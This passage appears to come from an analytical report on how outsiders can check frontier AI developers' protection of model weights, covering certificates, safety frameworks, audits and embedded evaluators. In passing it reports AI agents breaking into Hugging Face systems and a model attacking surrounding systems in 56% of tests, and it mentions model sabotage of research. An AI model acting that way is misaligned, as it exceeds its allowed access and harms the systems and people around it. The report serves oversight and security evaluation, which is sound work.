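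A SOC 2 report can contain a little outcome evidence. The AICPA's rules require the company to describe incidents that resulted from failed controls or that seriously broke its commitments to customers. METR, for example, reported no significant incidents after the examination date. OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to its *Trust Portal*. That period includes the May 2026 theft of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories, but ends eleven days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Customers can check whether the report mentions the theft. Even for them, the rule has a weakness, because a company could lose an unreleased model without breaking any commitment to a customer.

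### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to find and manage its information security risks. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks and records which of the standard's 93 listed controls apply. An outside certification body then audits the company and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, as Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) notes.

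Security certificates can attest to less than a reader might expect. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025), which covers Google's advertising products, states that because auditors check only samples, it "is not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. It lists well over a hundred data centres, but covers only the named advertising products in them, and only for business customers. An older certificate for Google's shared infrastructure, EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), applied to "selected production infrastructure" at a similar list of sites. A cluster of chips training a new model could be in one of those data centres and still be outside the scope of both certificates.

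ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the management of AI. It requires a company to have policies for developing AI responsibly, assess its risks and make particular people accountable for them. The standard is only partly about security, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that it "does not mandate specific AI controls". Each certificate again covers a chosen scope. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained one in 2024 for four named services and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

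Anthropic (2025) described its ISO 42001 certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. That description is fair, but having a framework does not mean that the risks are low. A company with an excellent procedure for assessing the danger of theft might correctly conclude that the danger was high.

### What the developers' certificates cover

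All four developers say they have a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The table shows what each publicly discloses about the report's scope and about its ISO certificates.

| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | Scope described in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2 | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT for businesses and schools, the API and Codex; for ISO 42001, "products and models" |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
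| Google | Type 2 | Yes | Yes | A long list of named services, including the Gemini app |
| xAI | Type 2 | Not mentioned in its FAQ | Not mentioned in its FAQ | None |

OpenAI is fairly precise about which products its certifications cover. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses, schools and developers and marks which standards apply to each. It also lists two versions for government customers, but not the ordinary ChatGPT that most people use. Anthropic names its certificates and says they apply to its commercial products. Google Cloud publishes a table of well over a hundred services, showing which ones its penetration testing report covers but not what the testers found. xAI's *Security* page says only that the company is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre.

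None of these descriptions mentions training clusters or the weights of unreleased models. The weights of released models are probably in scope, because a company has to keep copies on the systems that serve customers. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which approves Claude for use by state agencies, says that Claude's business version and API run in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A model still in training doesn't serve customers, so it doesn't need to be in that environment.

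OpenAI's *Security & privacy* has the wording that comes closest to covering training. It says that the company's ISO 42001 system covers its models in its role as an "AI producer", which plausibly includes how OpenAI develops them, but ISO 42001 is the standard with the least to do with theft. The full SOC 2 reports may also cover more systems than the public lists show. Some controls, such as background checks and rules for laptops, probably protect research systems too, since a company is unlikely to hire researchers and product engineers through separate procedures. But the public descriptions alone give no good reason to believe that an auditor examined the systems holding a developer's best unreleased model.

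Suppliers can also fall outside the scope. Texas granted its certificate on 9 April 2026, two days after the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview began, reportedly through a supplier's systems. The certificate could still be accurate, because it covers two services that Anthropic runs itself. It is valid until April 2029, by which time Anthropic will have replaced Claude's current models many times.

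Some badges on developers' websites involve no auditor. OpenAI writes that the registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has "evaluated" its business products. The registry's entry, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), labels this a self-assessment, in which the company answers a standard list of questions. xAI added its chatbot Grok to the same registry in January 2026, also with a questionnaire, according to the registry's *Listings for xAI* (2026). Anthropic's entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), is instead based on its ISO 42001 certificate but does not state the certificate's scope.

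### An access review that passes

If an auditor did examine the systems that hold a developer's unreleased weights, one of the controls would very likely be a quarterly access review, as in METR's report. In such a review, a manager confirms that each person who can reach the weights still needs to, and removes access for anyone who does not.

Suppose 40 engineers have access to the weights and a foreign intelligence service has taken over the account of one of them, Maya. She still works at the company and needs the weights for her job, so the manager correctly approves her access in March, June, September and December. The auditor asks for proof that the reviews took place and picks two of the four to check. The auditor finds the dated lists, the manager's approvals and a record showing that two people who had changed teams lost their access. The manager and the auditor have both done their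 jobs correctly, and the report lists no exceptions, even though the intruder has been logging in as Maya all year.

The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations lasted long enough to span at least one quarterly review, and the average BRICKSTORM intrusion would have spanned at least four. The review would be more likely to catch an intruder who created a new account, because a reviewer might notice an unfamiliar name, but even then the account could exist for three months before anyone looked.

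The review is still worth doing. If it cuts the list from 60 names to 40, a thief has a third fewer accounts to steal. Detecting somebody who is using a legitimate account is a job for other controls, such as alerts about unusual downloads. An auditor can also confirm that the alerts are switched on and that staff responded to a sample of them, but finding out whether a careful intruder would set them off requires a security red team.

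### Do certificates track results?

Examples of breaches at certified companies are easy to find. Microsoft's business email service had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification at the time of its 2023 intrusion. OpenAI's list of audited products included Codex in July 2026, around the time that Hacktron's researchers got into employees' Codex accounts. These cases show that certification does not guarantee that a company won't be breached, and no auditor claims that it does. The cases do not show whether certification makes breaches less common.

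The best-known comparison of certified and uncertified organisations is Edelman (2009), *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, which studied an older kind of certificate, the "trust seals" that many websites displayed in the 2000s to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked sites carrying the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, against a separate set of safety ratings, which flagged sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to have some positive value.

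Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A dishonest site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust, so dishonest sites will be especially keen to apply if the issuer checks little. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that issuers may be paid for each certificate and receive nothing for turning an applicant away, which makes the problem worse.

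TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, of which 100 are untrustworthy, and the issuer rejects 120, including half of the untrustworthy ones. Of the 880 that get a seal, 50 are untrustworthy. Screening has cut the untrustworthy share from 10% to 5.7%, but that is still more than twice the 2.5% among sites without a seal.

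In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it told the public it carried out. TRUSTe paid $200,000.

The seal study is only loosely relevant to frontier developers. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while Edelman's ratings measured other kinds of bad behaviour, so the difference in scope may explain part of the mismatch. SOC 2 examinations are also much more thorough than TRUSTe's certification, and accountants normally charge for the work whatever they conclude, although one who finds many exceptions may not be hired again. Adverse selection is also unlikely among companies whose customers all expect the same paperwork. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so having one doesn't help a customer choose between them.

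Evidence more directly about security comes from American hospitals, which could earn government payments by declaring that they met certain standards for electronic records, including a security risk assessment. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared breaches at hospitals that had declared this with breaches at similar hospitals that had not. At the declaring hospitals, breaches by outsiders fell at first but did not keep falling the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. The researchers found no link between the declaration and malicious breaches by insiders.

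Hospitals mostly declared their own compliance, so an independent audit might well do more. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the access review. Orderly procedures prevent mistakes and keep out some outsiders, but they do little to stop someone with a valid account and bad intentions, who may be the greatest danger to a frontier developer.

### A floor, and someone independent

The strongest argument for certificates is that audits are good at catching ordinary human and organisational failures, which Mandiant found cause most successful intrusions. To pass a Type 2 examination, a company has to close old accounts, install security updates, keep logs and prevent engineers from sharing a password. It has to do this all year and have records showing that it did.

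The British government runs a basic certification scheme called Cyber Essentials, which requires five groups of simple controls. It reports that organisations with those controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of the difference. Insurance claims also mostly concern ordinary crime, so the figure is evidence about RAND's security levels SL1 and perhaps SL2, but almost no evidence about protection against a state that wants to copy a model quietly.

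Because certification sets a minimum standard, the lack of a certificate is also informative. SOC 2 reports are so common among companies that sell software to businesses that a developer without one would need to explain why. It might be new, or it might have tried and found it could not pass.

The auditor's independence also matters, even though the company pays for the audit. Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, says that it is always independent of its clients, has a committee to protect its impartiality and lets anyone look up a client's certificate. Customers have to take that partly on trust, but an accountant or certifier who signs a false statement risks losing the right to sign others. The auditor also sees records that customers don't. A developer could claim on its website that it reviews access every quarter without ever doing so, but if it makes the same claim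 in a SOC 2 report, the auditor will ask to see the reviews.

Developers could make these reports much more useful without publishing any technical detail. The AICPA allows a report on a particular type of information, so a developer could commission a Type 2 report on its model weights wherever it keeps them, including on training clusters and at cloud providers. It could then publish the scope, the dates and the number of exceptions. Maya's intruder would still get past the access review, but outsiders would know that the auditor had examined the right systems.

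## What published safety frameworks say about security

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which protections it will have once its models become more dangerous, whereas an auditor's report describes protections that a company already has. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and that September Anthropic became the first company to adopt it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and eleven of those frameworks covered the security of model weights.

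In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain protections if a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model counts as High if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then apply a list of security controls while it develops the model, and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model counts as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and it needs stronger protection during development.

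Security belongs in these promises because someone who steals a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Tying the level of security to a model's capability means a company doesn't have to pay to defend a weak model against a foreign state.

A company's promise to protect a model once it becomes dangerous can fail in two ways. The company may test too late or not thoroughly enough to notice the danger, or it may describe the required protection so vaguely that almost any measure would satisfy it.

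### Five developers' standards

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table uses the 2025 versions that METR compared.

| Developer and framework | Standard for protecting weights | Attacker it covers | Who decides whether it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | At least its existing ASL-3 protections; SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
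| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A list of controls for High models; no list for Critical ones | "External and internal adversaries" of unstated strength | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability, as recommendations | The attacker at each RAND level | Internal councils |
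| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Protection against hacking and copying; for the most dangerous models, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | None named | Company leaders |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Enough to stop theft of critical model information | A motivated non-state attacker | The company |

In every row, the company decides whether it has met its own standard. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decision. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must approve a risk assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already just as risky.

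That argument matters because the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections in some circumstances, but concedes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to know whether those circumstances apply. Developers are outsiders to each other, so when none of them publishes results, OpenAI cannot easily show that its security is still better than a rival's, and Anthropic cannot easily tell what it has promised to match.

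As proof of security, the companies mostly publish descriptions of their controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document on its legal duties, lists encryption, approval by several people, penetration tests and the audits behind its certificates, but doesn't report what the tests or audits found. OpenAI had gone further in the Preparedness Framework in 2025, when it said it would periodically share findings and "key metrics" from security audits internally and summarise them publicly. A public summary with metrics would be evidence of results, but the commitment has no dates and doesn't specify which metrics.

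Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It commits to discussing how effective its protections are and to reporting noteworthy departures from what an earlier report described. It may redact the public version but must acknowledge each redaction. Some bad news has come out this way, such as the eleven months when filters on contractors' conversations were switched off. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation in Oxford, welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

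### Google's SL2 claim

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 described the company's security as aligned with RAND's SL2. Taken literally, this means that one capable professional with a few weeks and $10,000 would probably fail to steal the model. That is a modest claim for a company with Google's security expertise, and its actual security may well be better. The claim is still more useful than a long list of security controls, because it specifies an attacker and could be tested by hiring a professional to attempt the theft within those limits.

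The word "aligned" makes the claim more ambiguous. Google could mean that it expects to stop that attacker, that it has every measure on RAND's list for SL2, or that it has most of them. Its framework specifies controls "generally aligned" with a level, so the claim might still hold if a measure or two were missing. And since SL2 does not cover insiders, the claim would still hold if an employee stole the weights.

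Version 3.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers Google tests for and kept the tiered security levels. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could largely take over that research. These tiers make the SL2 claim more informative, because readers know to look for an SL3 claim if Google announces that a model has crossed the first AI research threshold.

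If they don't find one, however, Google will not have broken a promise, because it presents the levels as recommendations for the industry and has written that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do the same. That is reasonable for a company with competitors, since guarding one model well does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere, but it means a customer cannot treat the recommendation as a commitment to SL3.

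xAI's claim is bolder. A motivated non-state attacker could be a criminal gang with a million dollars, or an employee acting alone, and xAI makes no exception for either. Taken at face value, this is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, whose exceptions take up several lines. It would be a mistake to conclude that xAI is more secure. A company that has thought hard about who could rob it will usually have more exceptions to declare.

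### ASL-3 and the insider exception

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are its own sets of safeguards, separate from RAND's levels. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2025, the only insider threats explicitly outside the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer secretly working for a capable intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it announced that ASL-3 was in force for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

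Because Anthropic lowered the old standard just before it fell due, outsiders may suspect that the company could not meet it. Nothing public proves this, and Anthropic gave a different explanation. It said that a biological catastrophe becomes likely when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly change the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models able to automate AI research, where Anthropic's main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

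The point about research models is sound but limited. The point about weapons is weaker, because a single employee could post the weights online and give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic could not recall those weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it finds one. The risk depends on how many people could use the stolen copy, and the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to that. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but that doesn't make insider theft unlikely enough to ignore.

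The exception may also be much wider than it sounds. It covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which at an AI company could be a large share of the technical staff. An outsider who takes over one of their accounts has the same access they do. If 300 people could request access, and criminals had a 1% chance of taking over each person's account in a given year, the chance of their getting at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. (Both numbers are invented.)

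Anthropic could fairly answer that its standard still covers an attack through a stolen account, because the thief is a criminal. The company does have controls that would hinder the thief, including hardware keys and a second person's approval. But a control that would stop the thief would often stop the account's owner too. A company that is confident of stopping anyone who logs in as Maya, the engineer in the access review, should be fairly confident of stopping Maya herself. If it has to make an exception for her, outsiders should be less sure that it would stop someone using her account.

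Anthropic changed its promise first and so did not break it. Outsiders noticed only because the old wording was precise and Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons in a public log. If the standard had been "appropriate protection against insiders", the company could have made the same decision without changing the text.

The February 2026 rewrite gave up much more. In 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also planned a further level, ASL-4, that would protect model weights against states. The current policy lists protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. For models that could automate AI research, the company itself plans to fund ambitious security experiments and keep comprehensive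 logs of its AI development. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model it was developing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It tightened security, including the protection and encryption of the weights, and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on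 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

This is better evidence than the framework alone, because OpenAI did something expensive that the framework called for. It is hard to say how much the framework contributed to that decision. The company had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it might have tightened security after that embarrassment even without a framework.

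The episode also showed that the condition can take effect too late. OpenAI requires the stronger protections while it develops a Critical model, but it can only impose them once it suspects that the model is Critical. Some work on Astra did not meet the new requirements on 7 August, so the company had been developing a possibly Critical model under weaker ones, which made its weights easier to steal. A developer could avoid this by upgrading its security when it expects the next model to cross a threshold, as OpenAI's framework suggests for models it forecasts will become Critical.

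OpenAI also had not specified in advance what security a Critical model would require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticized the framework for not yet specifying responses to Critical capabilities. In the framework, OpenAI wrote only that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI still described the update as something it would do later. It therefore chose the standard when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet it, which frameworks are supposed to prevent.

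The published evidence is mostly about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also reports that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face case, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while its predecessor did so 56% of the time. On theft, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "checkpoint encryption" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company tightened access controls.

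Even this small detail is hard to interpret. OpenAI had already stated in May that it encrypted the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit. The encryption it announced in August could be an extra layer, or it could have closed a gap in what the May document described, and a customer would judge the company differently depending on which it was.

### Scorecards

Several groups score developers on what they publish. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House since 2023, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. The average score for weight security was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

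The researchers scored publicly disclosed behaviour, so the zeros for 11 companies mean that those companies had published nothing that earned a point, not that they left their weights unguarded. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed none of it, which is lower than a company that described mediocre controls at length. A company could also raise its score quickly by publishing more, without improving its security.

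Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' transparency, works similarly. OpenAI earned a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. That information is useful, but the point doesn't depend on how well the blocking works.

METR found that 11 of 12 frameworks dealt with weight security, which looks much better than the White House study's results, but the two studies covered different lists of companies and measured different things. METR recorded whether a company had written a policy on weight security, while Wang and colleagues looked for public signs that it had carried out a commitment. Together the figures suggest that developers find it much easier to promise security than to publish anything about delivering it. The figures don't show which developer would be easiest to steal from.

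### Promises that can be broken

A framework is evidence of good security only if a company with poor security would be less likely to publish it. For example, if half of all developers are secure, and 90% of the secure ones and 80% of the insecure ones would publish a vague promise, seeing that promise raises the chance that a developer is secure from 50% to only 53%. If the promise is precise, and 90% of secure developers would still make it but only 30% of insecure ones would risk being caught breaking it, the chance rises to 75%.

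That fear is realistic only if someone can tell when the company has broken its word. Breaches of some commitments in these frameworks would be much easier to detect than breaches of others.

| Commitment | What would break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Seven months without one | Anyone |
| OpenAI requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights | One person getting access alone | Staff, or an auditor who checks the logs |
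| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections stop most non-state attackers | Repeated thefts by criminals | Only someone who detects the thefts |
| OpenAI periodically summarises security findings in public | Unclear, since "periodically" has no limit | Nobody |
| OpenAI expects to update its framework before a model becomes Critical | Nothing, since it is only an expectation | Nobody |

Outsiders can most easily check commitments about paperwork, while the commitment that matters most to a victim of a stolen model is among the hardest to check. Commitments that are moderately hard to check, such as the approval rule, are probably the most useful. The approval rule concerns the weights directly, and employees could recognise a single violation as a clear breach. OpenAI added another commitment of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. If its monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model and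 staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In July, staff had instead restarted the tests two days after an alert.

Violating a safety framework can now also be illegal. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI (2026) designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in separate documents. So a developer could abandon its most ambitious promise without violating the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, although a prosecutor might still argue that the promise misled the public.

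The threat of fines also gives lawyers a reason to choose wording that nobody can violate. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" security measures and writes that the granting of access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged". OpenAI could log nothing without contradicting that sentence. But it also states, without qualification, that it encrypts its weights and requires several people to approve access. These statements deserve the most weight from customers because OpenAI would have the most trouble explaining them away.

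Employees are best placed to notice a false claim. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected violations anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026 it also promised to show the unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees this for at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. Restricting access is a sensible protection against theft, but it also means fewer people could contradict the report.

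## Outside evaluators who see confidential evidence

Employees can compare a developer's claims with what happens inside the company, but the company pays their salaries. A developer can instead let an outsider read its confidential records, question its staff and publish a conclusion. Customers would then learn whether the evidence supports the company's claims without seeing details that could help a thief or a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have such outsiders, called embedded evaluators, working inside the company, but these evaluators have published mostly about AI models and research, not protection against theft.

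### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out how a full system of this kind might work. They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep access to non-public information. An audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, so it could include the training clusters that developers don't mention when they publicly describe their certificates.

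The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion. They are unrelated to RAND's security levels, which measure the strongest attacker a company could stop. An AAL-4 audit could show that a developer's security is terrible. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels for safety and security together, and the last column of the table below applies them to theft.

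| Level | How the auditor works | What a good result would let a reader believe about security |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly examines one system | That system has the protections the company described, if its account was honest |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The main controls on the weights exist and work, including for unreleased models |
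| AAL-3 | Takes even less for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The auditor did not overlook an important system, and has checked most of what the company said |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The company is not hiding a theft or a failed test that it knows about |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level achieved in practice at the time. They want every frontier developer to start there, and the leading ones to move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise that a developer isn't concealing a theft.

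Even an AAL-4 audit could miss a theft that the company had missed. In the earlier example, where a company detected half its breaches and 40% of those became public, a year with no public breach lowered an outsider's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 10% to 8.2%. If an auditor made sure that every detected breach became public, 950 of 1,000 such years would have no public breach, and 50 of those 950 would have an undetected one. A year with no public breach would then lower the outsider's estimate to 5.3%. The estimate could fall much further only if the company got better at detecting intruders.

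Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if an auditor had checked the security of the weights in two data centres, the conclusion might lapse when the company copied them to a third. An ISO 27001 certificate, by contrast, is valid for three years.

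How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit AI models. They varied how far each auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. More queries and computing power helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing inside the model was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another.

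They did not study company networks, but a similar distinction probably applies to security records. To find out how many former employees can still log in, an auditor can check more names. If she suspects the company doctored the list, she needs access to the system that produced it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. She is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. Developers make no standard, verifiable claims about that risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Her objection is weaker for theft, because RAND has described the attackers and listed minimum defences, and security firms have long experience of breaking into networks. Protection against ordinary criminals may be one of the easiest things to audit at a frontier developer.

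### Paying the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, that could withdraw accreditation.

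Under these rules a developer could still be its auditor's most important customer, and the proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could all contribute to a fund that assigned the auditors, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three groups that assess AI models, contributed to the proposal. All three organisations now work as evaluators at OpenAI and could gain influence, and perhaps income, if audits became common. Under the proposal, auditors should disclose this kind of interest, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

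METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment of the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. An unpaid evaluator has one less reason to be lenient, but it may still want the company to invite it back.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

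On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but both have less access and more limited rights to publish.

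In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

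That fear is reasonable, since METR now has staff at both companies. But one precaution under discussion, having employees observe the evaluators, could do a lot of damage. An engineer who knew that managers had recorded an intrusion as "suspicious activity" would be much less likely to tell the evaluators with a colleague in the room. Another person told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

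Earlier agreements had given the companies more power. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Anthropic could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, though METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed a review published on 20 October, whose terms predated the new arrangement. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

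A developer's veto over publication mainly deprives readers of unfavourable reviews. Suppose half of all developers have adequate security, and an evaluator would approve 90% of those and 20% of the others. A favourable review then raises the chance that a developer's security is adequate from 50% to 82%, even if the developer has a veto, because it has no reason to block praise. An unfavourable review would lower the chance to 11%, but a developer with a veto could block it, and readers could not tell whether a review had been blocked or never commissioned. If evaluators soften their drafts to avoid a veto, favourable reviews also become less informative.

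### METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

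Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government bank examiner. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, but Anthropic can end METR's access if it is willing to accept the embarrassment. It is also fair to say that METR is close to Anthropic, although METR has criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

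In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish serious disagreements like this one, but a finding that somebody had stolen Anthropic's best model would strain the relationship much more.

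Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It called both near misses and increased its spending on security. The short post gives readers more evidence about security outcomes than they usually get from a frontier developer, including an account of a failed attack.

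### METR's report on the speed of AI research

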